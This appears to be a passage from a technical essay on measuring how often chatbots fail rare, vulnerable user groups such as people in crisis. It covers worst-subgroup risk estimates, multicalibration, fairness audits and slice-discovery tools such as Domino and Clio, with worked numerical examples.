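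A related result comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that put an interval around each prediction and guarantee how often the interval contains the truth, usually only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but might be right for none of those under 25. The paper examines a stronger guarantee, that intervals contain the truth 95% of the time in every subgroup above a minimum size, with no assumptions about the data.

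A crude way to get this is to limit misses across the whole population. If subgroups of at least 10% must have no more than 5% misses, allowing only 0.5% misses overall is enough, because even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. This makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that when the recorded features vary continuously, no method can do essentially better. For subgroups of 0.15%, the crude method would need 99.9925% coverage overall, or 75 misses per million, the same figure as for W. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating a mean or median from a person's features. Those results are closer to an evaluator's problem, since a group's risk is a mean.

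Hu and colleagues examined robust training, which minimises the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions instead of the average loss. Developers can't easily train on pass/fail losses, so they use a smooth substitute. With common substitutes, unlimited data and a completely flexible model, robust training can return the best ordinary classifier. With limited data, it is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to the largest errors.

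Hu and colleagues also tested this on four datasets with known subcategories. Under an unfavourable mix of the subcategories, robust training had higher error than ordinary training on all four. On letter recognition, its error was 60.1%, against 52.1% for ordinary training. When they told the robust method which subcategory each case belonged to, its error fell to 43.0%, but its error on the original mix was 34.2%, nearly double the 17.5% for ordinary training.

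### Grading mistakes in the tail

So far we have assumed that the losses are correct. In practice, some good replies get a failing grade, and these errors can greatly inflate W. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 0.03% of good replies, about 300 in a million. With group labels, Model B's measured crisis risk would rise only from 2% to 2.03%. But W at α = 0.15% would rise to 1 for both models, because all 300 errors would land in the tail. Even clinicians often disagree about replies to distressed users. Recipes and packing lists are easier to grade, but an error rate below 0.03% would still be hard to achieve.

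Missed failures lower W, which is arguably worse, because W bounds only the risk calculated from the grades. If graders overlook a certain kind of harmful reply, a group that often receives such replies could have a true risk above W.

In a second paper, *DORO* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues showed how much mistakes in the data matter for training. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and tracked accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Two robust training methods, one based on CVaR, were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated wildly. When the researchers removed the 1,000 training cases, out of 5,049, that an ordinary model fitted worst, the robust methods became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the robust methods deteriorated badly again, while ordinary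 training became only slightly less accurate.

Removing the worst-fitting cases may also remove people who are merely hard to predict, so the first half of this experiment doesn't prove that mistakes were the cause. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

The remedy, DORO, discards a fraction of the cases with the highest losses and computes the worst case over the rest. The user has to choose this fraction, which should be at least the true share of bad data, but that share is unknown. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's training algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate a mean.

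Discarding cases is risky when an evaluator is looking for a rare group, whatever the algorithm. If we discard the worst 0.10% of conversations, W at α = 0.15% falls to 0.20 for Model A and 0.22 for Model B. Model A's figure matches its true crisis risk only by coincidence. If we discard 0.15%, no failures remain and both models get a perfect score. A cut of that size can remove a group of 0.15% entirely. It seems safer to have a second person reread the failures, since there are only about 1,300 per model. This catches good replies that were graded as failures, but not the reverse.

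### Real groups are not arbitrary sets

An obvious objection is that nobody cares about arbitrary sets of users. The worst subpopulation in W is usually a mix of users with little in common except that the model failed them, such as one who got a bad packing list and another who got a bad reply about suicide. People in crisis form a more useful group because they have something in common besides poor responses from the chatbot.

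Researchers avoid the impossibility results by restricting what counts as a group. Barber and colleagues suggest covering only groups of patients who resemble one another. Krishnaswamy and colleagues allow any group that a straight boundary in the recorded features can separate from everyone else. On the COMPAS dataset, their method for such groups nearly halved the largest shortfall relative to the best classifier for each group, but overall accuracy fell from 75% to 70%.

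Even with such restrictions, rare groups are hard to cover. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of the permitted groups by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. For groups with a straight boundary, it is the number of features plus one. The method works well when the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/log²(n), where δ is the minimum share and n is the number of cases. With a million cases and a minimum share of 0.15%, this expression is about 8. That is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but it suggests that the method can handle only a handful of features, and a conversation has far more.

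Jain and colleagues make the less obvious assumption that a model's predictions about a neglected group rely on different training examples than its predictions about everyone else. They estimate how much each training example influences each prediction, then look for the cases with the most unusual pattern of influence. On the bird photographs described earlier, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% without any group labels. A version with group labels for a small validation set reached 87.2%.

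These results are impressive, but the method also requires choosing a group size. Jain and colleagues set the worse-served group at 35% of the validation examples in each class, more than 200 times the share of people in crisis. An outside evaluator of a chatbot would also lack the training data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) avoids group labels in training by considering only groups that depend on features in a simple way, but it still uses some labels to tune its settings.

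We don't know whether people in crisis fit any of these descriptions. Those who write openly about suicide probably resemble one another in the log, but the user who replaced words with coloured shapes probably resembles nobody else in it. We can't determine from an unlabelled log how many users are like that, for the same reason that we can't use it to distinguish World 1 from World 2. To check the assumption, we need at least some conversations whose group membership is known.

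Molinari recommends starting with what the data imply alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting what each changes. Molinari also cites a warning by the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing assumptions because they produce a definite answer. For Model A, an evaluator would begin by reporting a crisis risk between 0 and 87%. If a further assumption narrowed that to between 15 and 25%, readers could see that the narrower range depended almost entirely on the assumption, and could decide whether they believed it.

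## Measuring the worst case over recorded features

One way to stop arbitrary sets of conversations from counting as groups is to allow only groups defined by the recorded features, Z. For a chatbot, these features might be the user's language and country, the time of day, the length of the conversation, and whether it triggered an automatic safety filter. A conversation that went wrong is then grouped with all the others that share its features, most of which went well, so two conversations no longer form a group just because both went wrong.

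Li and colleagues build this into W by replacing each conversation's loss with μ(Z), the mean loss of all conversations with the same features. W is then the mean of μ(Z) over the fraction α of conversations where it is highest. In the earlier table of ten conversations, the only recorded feature is age, so W at α = 20% falls from 0.75 to 0.30, the mean loss of the younger users. The two users in crisis had a mean loss of 0.50, so W is no longer an upper bound on their loss.

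With one or two simple features, an evaluator can find μ by averaging. With twenty, most combinations of values occur once or not at all, so the evaluator has to estimate μ with a prediction model, whose errors carry over into W.

### Estimating the tail in two stages

Li and colleagues first predict the losses and then measure the tail:

1. Split the log at random into several equal parts and set one aside.
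2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from Z. Any standard machine-learning method will do. Note the cutoff that separates the highest α share of predictions from the rest.
3. Apply the model to the part set aside, and take the mean prediction over the worst α share.
4. For the conversations above the cutoff, find the mean difference between actual and predicted loss, and add it to the result of step 3.
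5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Step 4 corrects first-order bias. The correction is negative if the predictions in the tail are too high on average and positive if they are too low. When the cutoff selects exactly a share α of conversations, the predictions in steps 3 and 4 cancel, so the estimate is the mean actual loss of the selected conversations. The prediction model then affects the estimate only by choosing which conversations are in the tail.

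Suppose a log has 10,000 conversations with pass/fail losses, and α is 5%. The tail contains 500 conversations, with a mean predicted failure rate of 30%. If 120 of them actually failed, the correction is −6 percentage points and the estimate is 24%. The confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, where σ² is the sum of the variation in how far the predictions rise above the cutoff and the variation of the actual losses around the predictions. If the predictions in the tail are spread evenly between 20% and 40%, the interval runs from about 20% to 28%.

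This interval is valid in large samples under two main conditions. First, the largest prediction error must shrink faster than n^(−1/3), so it can shrink more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2) rate for a simple average. Second, the values of μ must be spread smoothly around the cutoff. A single yes/no feature breaks the second condition because μ then takes only two values, but in that case we can average within each value of the feature and don't need a prediction model.

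A poor prediction model tends to make the model under test look safer. If it ranks conversations badly, the tail it selects isn't the worst one, so the actual losses there are lower than W. This matters more for small groups. Li and colleagues' error bound multiplies the mean absolute error of the predictions by 2/α. The multiplier is 40 at α = 5% and 1,333 at α = 0.15%, where a mean error of 0.01 percentage points could move the estimate by 13 points. Real errors may have a smaller effect than this bound allows, but Li and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty with small α is fundamental.

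The evaluator can compute the certificate described earlier from the same estimates. Because W never rises as α grows, a binary search can find the smallest acceptable α. The certificate covers only groups that the recorded features can define.

### Blood thinners and satellite images

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients to compare four models that predict the dose: linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost. Earlier research had found that linear regression did at least as well on average as more complicated models, but it might still have done worse for some patients. When Z included every recorded feature, the W of linear regression closely matched that of the other three, even at α = 5%. This is a good reason to keep the simplest model. However, all four models predicted much worse for some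 patients, with a loss in the worst 5% of up to six times the average.

The second experiment tested whether W could predict future problems. The models sorted satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use. Li and colleagues calculated W on images taken up to 2013, then checked how the models performed on images from 2016 to 2018. Z included location, year, cloud cover and, in one version, the correct category.

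| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa | Loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

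DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a lower W, by a margin that grew as α shrank, and it performed best on the later images. ResNet-18 and another version of CLIP WiSE had the same average loss of 2.84, but at α = 10% W was 5.05 for ResNet-18 and 3.47 for CLIP WiSE. On the later images, their average losses were 3.36 and 2.85, respectively.

CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of only 1.6, so choosing by average loss would also have selected it. Li and colleagues adjusted the confidence of its predictions until its average loss matched that of the worst other model, to test whether choosing by W would still select it. The adjustment probably made the model less confident, which reduces extreme losses, so part of its advantage in the tail may come from the adjustment. The adjustment can't explain the model's higher accuracy on later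 images, because changing confidence in this way doesn't change which category the model ranks first.

The losses here were also graded rather than pass/fail. Pass/fail losses make μ harder to estimate, and Li and colleagues leave a thorough study of them to future work. Even with graded losses, the fitted predictions for one model clearly understated its most extreme losses.

### When the features miss the group

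A useless Z makes every model look safe, which is the main weakness of this approach. Suppose the only recorded feature is whether the account number is odd or even, which has nothing to do with crises or failures. μ is then the same for every conversation, and W equals the average risk at every α, which is 0.130% for Model A and 0.133% for Model B. With a limit of 5%, the certificate would cover groups of every size for both models, even though Model A fails in 20% of crisis conversations.

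A more informative feature helps, but only in part. Suppose that an automatic flag marks 0.15% of traffic, or 1,500 conversations in a million, and that half of the flagged conversations are crises. For Model A, the mean loss of flagged conversations is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.10% = 10.05%.

The same calculation gives 1.07% for Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in crisis conversations | 20% | 2% |
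| W at α = 0.15%, unrelated feature | 0.130% | 0.133% |
| W at α = 0.15%, flag | 10.05% | 1.07% |

The flag is good enough to rank the models correctly and to reject Model A at a limit of 5%. But the measured risk is only about half the true risk, and a smaller α wouldn't raise it, because every flagged conversation has the same μ. If fewer than about a quarter of the flagged conversations were crises, Model A would pass.

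W doesn't bound the crisis risk here because, when groups depend on Z, the bound also requires that conversations in the group do no worse, on average, than others with the same features. That condition is far from met among the flagged conversations, where Model A fails in 20% of the crises and 0.10% of the rest. We can't tell from the log alone whether the condition holds, for the same reason that we couldn't use it to distinguish the two worlds described earlier.

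Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a real example of features that hide a problem. They estimated the probability that answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were correct, and adjusted the estimates to be accurate within each topic. On computer-security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the mean estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't. The percentages imply fewer than 100 answers in total, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but grouping by topic alone clearly hid a difference in accuracy between these two sets of answers.

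Using features of the reasoning as well as the topics reduced the squared error of the estimates by 4.5 to 15.0% on four question sets. A chatbot's reasoning might be similarly useful if it is logged, because signs of distress may appear there and in no other field.

With perfect estimates of μ, adding a feature never lowers W. In the satellite experiment, W was fairly low when Z was region and year, and rose sharply when Li and colleagues added the correct category to Z. An evaluator can therefore report W for several choices of Z, from coarse to detailed. A large rise means the coarser features missed differences in risk. If W barely rises, the features may all miss the same group.

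### Using the conversation itself

The richest choice of Z is the whole input, meaning everything in the conversation before the reply being graded. Every input may be different, so we can't simply average the loss over identical inputs. One option is to train a language model to predict the loss from the text. The two-stage method allows this, and one of its error bounds depends on how well the model predicts the loss on new data, not on the model's complexity. But the predictions must still be good for rare conversations, and the model can't detect a crisis that the text doesn't reveal.

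With a generative model, we can instead estimate each input's failure probability from the pass/fail results of the repeated runs described earlier, without needing to find similar conversations. The rates in the running example now refer to single replies.

If we knew these probabilities exactly, and risk were uniform within each part of the example, the tail at α = 0.15% would be exactly the 1,500 crisis inputs. W would then have the correct value, 20% for Model A and 2% for Model B, without anyone labelling a crisis.

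In practice we have to estimate the probabilities, and ten runs per input are too few. For Model B, the number of non-crisis inputs with exactly one failure in ten runs would be about

998,500 × 10 × 0.0013 × 0.9987⁹ ≈ 12,800.

Each of these has an estimated failure probability of 10%, although the true value is 0.13%. The expected numbers of inputs with failures are as follows:

| Failures in ten runs of Model B | Crisis inputs | Other inputs | Places in the tail |
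|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 24 | 75 | about 100 |
| One | 250 | about 12,800 | about 1,400 |

The tail has 1,500 places. About 100 go to inputs with two or more failures, nearly all with exactly two, and inputs with one failure fill the rest. The estimate of W is therefore

(100 × 20% + 1,400 × 10%) / 1,500 ≈ 10.7%.

That is more than five times the true value, because chance failures on ordinary inputs make up most of the tail. For Model A, the same procedure gives about 21%, close to the true 20%, because its crisis inputs fail often enough to make up most of the tail.

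The overestimate arises because the same runs both select the tail and measure its risk. We could instead select the 1,500 inputs with ten runs and measure their risk with fresh runs. We would then expect 12.8% for Model A and 0.19% for Model B, both too low because many selected inputs aren't crises. On average, reusing the runs overestimates W and using fresh runs underestimates it, so the true value lies between 12.8% and 21% for Model A and between 0.19% and 10.7% for Model B. These ranges don't overlap, so ten runs are enough to show that Model A is worse, but not that Model B meets the 5% limit.

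With 100 runs per input, the overestimate for Model B falls to about 2.8%, but this requires grading 100 million replies. Limiting the extra runs to inputs that failed at least once in the first ten would reduce the grading, but it would discard most of the crisis group, because about 82% of crisis inputs wouldn't have failed in those ten runs under Model B.

These results also depend heavily on the assumption of uniform risk. Suppose all the ordinary failures came from inputs that the model always gets wrong, such as questions about a fact it doesn't know. For Model A, 999 such inputs would enter the tail first and leave room for only 501 crisis inputs, so W would be 73%. For Model B, W would be 87%, so the ranking would be wrong again, even with unlimited runs. Reruns remove failures due to chance, but they can't separate crisis inputs from other inputs that the model consistently handles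 badly.

### Auditing a declared family of groups

An evaluator can also define a family of groups in advance, such as every combination of the recorded features, and check them all. Checking one feature at a time isn't enough. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, in which a classifier accepts every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. Its acceptance rate is still 50% for men, women, black people and white people.

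Their measure of unfairness multiplies a group's share by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit through noise, but it also makes people in crisis almost irrelevant. Applied to failure rates, the measure gives Model A

0.0015 × (20% − 0.13%) ≈ 0.03%.

Even if Model A failed in every crisis conversation, the result would be only 0.15%, so an audit with a tolerance of 1% would never flag this group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes the same problem in a related measure and therefore also reports errors divided by each group's share. For users in crisis, an evaluator should likewise look at the risk itself and set a minimum group size separately.

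Thirty yes/no features define more than a billion groups if a group can require any subset of them. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle is computation, not the amount of data. The sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, but they prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. This means finding a rule that predicts an outcome better than guessing, without assuming that any available rule is perfect.

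The two tasks are linked because if the model fails unusually often on a group, membership in that group helps predict failure, and a rule that predicts failure picks out a group with an unusual failure rate. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve these tasks for every dataset, even for groups as simple as combinations of yes/no features. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a variant of the problem, but also finds strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups.

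These results describe the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues, for example, successfully used simple regression to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. A search like this can prove that a badly served group exists by finding one, but it may also miss a group that exists.

Multicalibration is a related approach. A predictor is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 10% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 10%, and likewise for every other value. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this to hold approximately within every group in a declared family. Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no large error. If an evaluator applies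 this algorithm to predictions of failure, the mean prediction for any declared group is close to that group's actual failure rate.

The amount of data that guarantees success grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises much faster as the smallest group's share shrinks, in proportion to that share to the power −3/2. Lowering the smallest share from 5% to 0.15% therefore takes about 190 times as much data. The search for errors is also as hard as weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that the recorded attributes may be too limited to identify the people who need protection, in which case the guarantee may mean little.

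Multicalibration is nevertheless practical at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that doesn't need a list of protected groups and that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same algorithm to language models that grade other models' responses. This could be useful because a grader that is accurate overall may still be too lenient in certain kinds of conversation. The correction requires some trustworthy grades to learn from.

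### Checking many groups at once

Anyone who examines hundreds of groups will find some that look bad by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) calculates margins of error that hold for all groups together. It uses the bootstrap, which creates new versions of the log by drawing conversations from it at random with replacement. For each new version, the method records the largest deviation from the original estimates across all groups, after scaling for group size. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin for every group. With 95% confidence, no group's true risk lies beyond its margin.

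Guarding against chance findings can raise the upper limit on a group's risk by surprisingly little. Suppose Model B fails in 16 of the 1,500 flagged conversations. If this is the only group we examine, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 1.6%. If it is one of 1,000 groups, a simple correction that divides the permitted error probability by 1,000 raises the limit to about 2.5%. The bootstrap usually gives a tighter limit because it accounts for overlap between groups. Both limits are well below 5%, but they apply only to flagged conversations, and the true crisis risk of 2% is above the 1.6% limit.

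Cherian and Candès limit the chance of wrongly certifying even one group, but for flags they limit only the expected proportion that are false, because wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly flagging one. They searched COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, for groups in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. With the expected proportion of false flags limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Certificates are harder to get. In one simulation, their recommended method certified 74% of the groups that deserved it with 1,600 cases, but only 15% with 100 cases.

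Very small groups remain a problem. The margin normally widens in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. Below a set threshold, which is 1% of the data in their examples, it widens much faster to keep the bootstrap reliable. With that threshold, the margin for a group that makes up 0.15% of the data is about 17 times as wide as the normal rule would give. An evaluator with a very large log could lower the threshold.

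van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, try to reduce the noise in small groups by adding synthetic test cases. They train a generative model on the whole test set, produce many artificial members of the small group, and measure the model's performance on those. In their experiments on data in tables, this gave more accurate estimates than the real cases alone. The method borrows patterns from the rest of the data, so it should work best when the small group resembles other people in most respects. That is a risky assumption for people in crisis, and the evaluator must still be able to define the group from recorded features.

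A declared family can also be infinite, for example if it includes every possible range of ages or conversation lengths. Cherian and Candès suggest flagging groups in such a family by splitting the log in two. The evaluator can fit a regression tree, which repeatedly divides the data by one feature at a time, on the first half to find a few groups with high losses. The evaluator then tests only those groups on the second half, which was not used to choose them.

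## Searching the logs for groups that fail

A regression tree can only divide a log by recorded features that the evaluator has chosen in advance. If badly served users share something that no recorded feature captures, we have to look for it in the conversations themselves. A slice is a set of cases that share a characteristic, and slice discovery is an automatic search for coherent slices on which a model does badly. We don't need to name the group until the search has found cases that seem to belong together.

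The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that cases with similar content get similar lists.
2. Cluster the cases, using both their embeddings and the model's errors.
3. Have a person or a language model read examples from each cluster with many errors and describe what they have in common.
4. Find new cases that fit the description and measure the failure rate on those.

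The second step has to balance content against errors when forming clusters. If clusters depend only on content, they follow topics, and one topic can mix well-served and badly served users. If errors count for too much, all the failures end up in one cluster regardless of topic, which is again the arbitrary worst subpopulation.

### Two early methods

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduced GEORGE, a method for image classifiers that takes its embeddings from the classifier under test, just before the final answer. The classifier's answer depends only on these embeddings, so if it does worse on one kind of image than on another with the same correct label, the embeddings of the two kinds must differ at least somewhat.

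This argument fails for chatbot users who hide a crisis, because the same reply to the same words can be fine for one person and dangerous for another, even though the two exchanges have identical embeddings.

GEORGE found a real weakness in a classifier of skin-lesion photographs. GEORGE had no information about biopsies, but in 70% of runs it produced a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign lesion had needed a biopsy.

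The clusters were less reliable for measuring how bad a problem was. On the bird photographs described earlier, accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% in the worst cluster and 63.3% in the true worst group. On photographs of faces, accuracy was 56.7% in the worst cluster and 40.3% in the true worst group. With embeddings from a different network, accuracy in the worst cluster of faces fell to 33.9%, so changing the embeddings alone moved the estimate by more than 20 points.

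Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even when these were well separated from the rest. Using more clusters helped, but it also created spurious ones, which made worst-case performance look worse than it was. GEORGE therefore makes extra clusters and filters them. The rarest group in the experiments was the handwritten digit 8, which made up 1.2% of its class. In 80% of runs, one cluster contained at least 74% of the 8s, and 8s made up at least 54% of that cluster.

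In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) presented a method of the same name that clusters examples by their embeddings, correct labels and model predictions. The embeddings place images and text in the same space, so a phrase close to a cluster can serve as its description. They tested the method in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The slices they called rare made up 1% to 10% of a class, so even the rarest were several times as common as people in crisis.

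### Do the descriptions hold up?

A cluster is of little use until someone can describe what it contains. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use slices to make correct statements about a model. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they picked photographs at random from the model's errors.

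Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

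| Photographs chosen by | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random choice among errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the baseline, in which people looked at a random handful of errors, was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. People using the baseline were right about a third of the time, which is better than one might expect. A log with 1,300 failures is small enough to read in full, and doing that first seems sensible before trying anything more elaborate.

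The students could not tell from a slice whether their hypothesis about it was right. When the description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Students also saw different things in the same slice. Three students described each one, and they all agreed on only a quarter of the slices and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

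### A slice is not the whole concept

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a coherent slice can mislead because these methods select for errors, so the slice may contain a group's failures and leave out most of its successes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of completeness, in which a model does badly on the discovered slice but often not on the full set of examples that fit its description.

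Suppose a log contains 4,000 conversations about bereavement, of which 12 failed. The failure rate is 0.3%, about twice the average for Models A and B. A search that returned only 40 of those conversations, including 8 of the failures, would give a rate of 20%.

A model can have a low failure rate for the whole concept and still fail often for a smaller group within it. All 12 failures might come from bereaved users who also mention wanting to die. In that case, the description was too broad, and the evaluator should try a narrower one.

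To check a description, the evaluator needs every case that fits it, or a fair sample of them. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, which turns a description into a yes/no question and has a language model answer it for every case in the dataset. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about location.

The best fully automatic version of SemSlicer had an average F1 score of 72% across 26 known slices. F1 combines the share of the slice that the tool finds with the share of its selections that are correct. On a set of online comments in which every slice made up less than 3% of the data, the average was 57%. However, when the researchers reread 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly, they judged that 24 belonged in the slice and that the human annotators had missed them.

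Despite these errors, SemSlicer flagged all seven slices on which the models did significantly worse than average, and wrongly flagged only one other. Labelling 6,000 comments without human help cost at most $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. At the same price per comment, labelling a million would cost under $300, although conversations are longer and so would cost more.

### Clustering conversations

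Language models now do much of the describing and sorting of chatbot logs. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio embeds the answers and groups them with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Another model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The estimated cost was about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

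Clio clusters conversations by content, but an analyst can colour the clusters by another measure, such as the share of refusals. With a loss for each conversation, the analyst could look for clusters with a high mean loss. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar with Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications. This method found failing groups that nobody had listed beforehand, but it depends on Claude's scores being right.

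In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 broad categories. This suggests that it handles large topics well, but each category averaged 5% of the data, 33 times the share of people in crisis. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the conversations.

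Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for those researchers, describes several weaknesses of using Claude to label and cluster conversations. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, and cluster titles tend to make minor issues sound serious. The published accuracy figures don't cover questions about a user's emotional state, although those are the figures we would most want for people in crisis. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to understand what each category contains.

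Privacy protection can also hide small groups, because the system drops or merges clusters with too few users or conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio with planted conversations and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of target chats. Outside auditors hired by Anthropic could not identify any user from the released data, but the company still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which would protect users but hide more small groups. Anthropic's safety staff can run the system without the minimums, so they can look for small clusters that outside researchers would not see.

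*PARLEY* (2026), a study of language models solving puzzles together, had a model describe each failure in general terms before clustering, so that the clusters would not depend on a particular puzzle's vocabulary. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an annotator confirm whether selected errors belonged together. In their tests on toxic comments, choosing the errors the method was least certain about gave good accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. If that held for 1,300 chatbot failures, someone would need to judge 26 to 130 of them.

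### Two hundred clusters and no real problem

Clusters can look bad by chance, just as groups defined in advance can. Suppose an evaluator sorts 100,000 conversations into 200 clusters of 500, and the true failure rate is 0.13% in every one of them. There is no badly served cluster to find. A cluster has 0.65 failures on average, and the chance that it has four or more is about

1 − e^(−0.65) × (1 + 0.65 + 0.65²/2 + 0.65³/6) ≈ 0.44%.

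The chance that this happens in at least one of the 200 clusters is

1 − (1 − 0.0044)^200 ≈ 59%.

Four failures in 500 conversations is a failure rate of 0.8%, six times the true rate. The evaluator can also expect five or six clusters with at least three failures. Someone who reads the failures in the worst cluster will probably find a plausible explanation for them, since the conversations already share a topic. If the clustering used the errors as well as the content, the worst cluster will look even worse.

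The remedy is to split the log into a discovery sample and a confirmation sample, as with the regression tree. The evaluator writes down a description or rule for each suspicious cluster before looking at the confirmation sample. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino this way, fitting the slices on one part of the data and applying them to another.

The confirmation sample has to be large because failures are rare. With 500 new conversations from the suspicious cluster, a true rate of 0.8% would produce fewer than four failures about 43% of the time. With 2,000, we would expect 16 failures if the rate is 0.8% and between two and three if it is 0.13%. Seven or more would be good evidence of a problem, since a rate of 0.13% would produce that many less than 2% of the time. Because the cluster makes up 0.5% of traffic, finding 2,000 new conversations from it means sorting through about 400,000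 more. If the evaluator tries to confirm several clusters, they have to correct for that number of clusters, but not for all 200.

The rule for assigning new conversations to a group must not use their losses, or it will select for failures again. If the evaluator adjusts the group's description after seeing the confirmation results, those results no longer count as confirmation. Fresh data also don't correct a biased grader. If the grader wrongly fails replies to dark fiction, a cluster of dark fiction will look bad in both samples.

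### Why people in crisis may not form a cluster

If crises make up 0.15% of traffic, the same 100,000 conversations would include 150 of them. Whether a search finds them depends on which clusters they fall into. The table shows the expected failure rate in each cluster that contains them, using the failure rates of Models A and B.

| Where the 150 crisis conversations end up | Model A | Model B |
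|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster of 500 | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Spread evenly over 10 clusters | 0.7% | 0.19% |
| Spread evenly over all 200 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Only the 6.1% exceeds what chance can produce. Model B's crisis risk of 2% is about 15 times its average, but even a cluster containing all the crises has a rate below the 0.8% that often appears when nothing is wrong.

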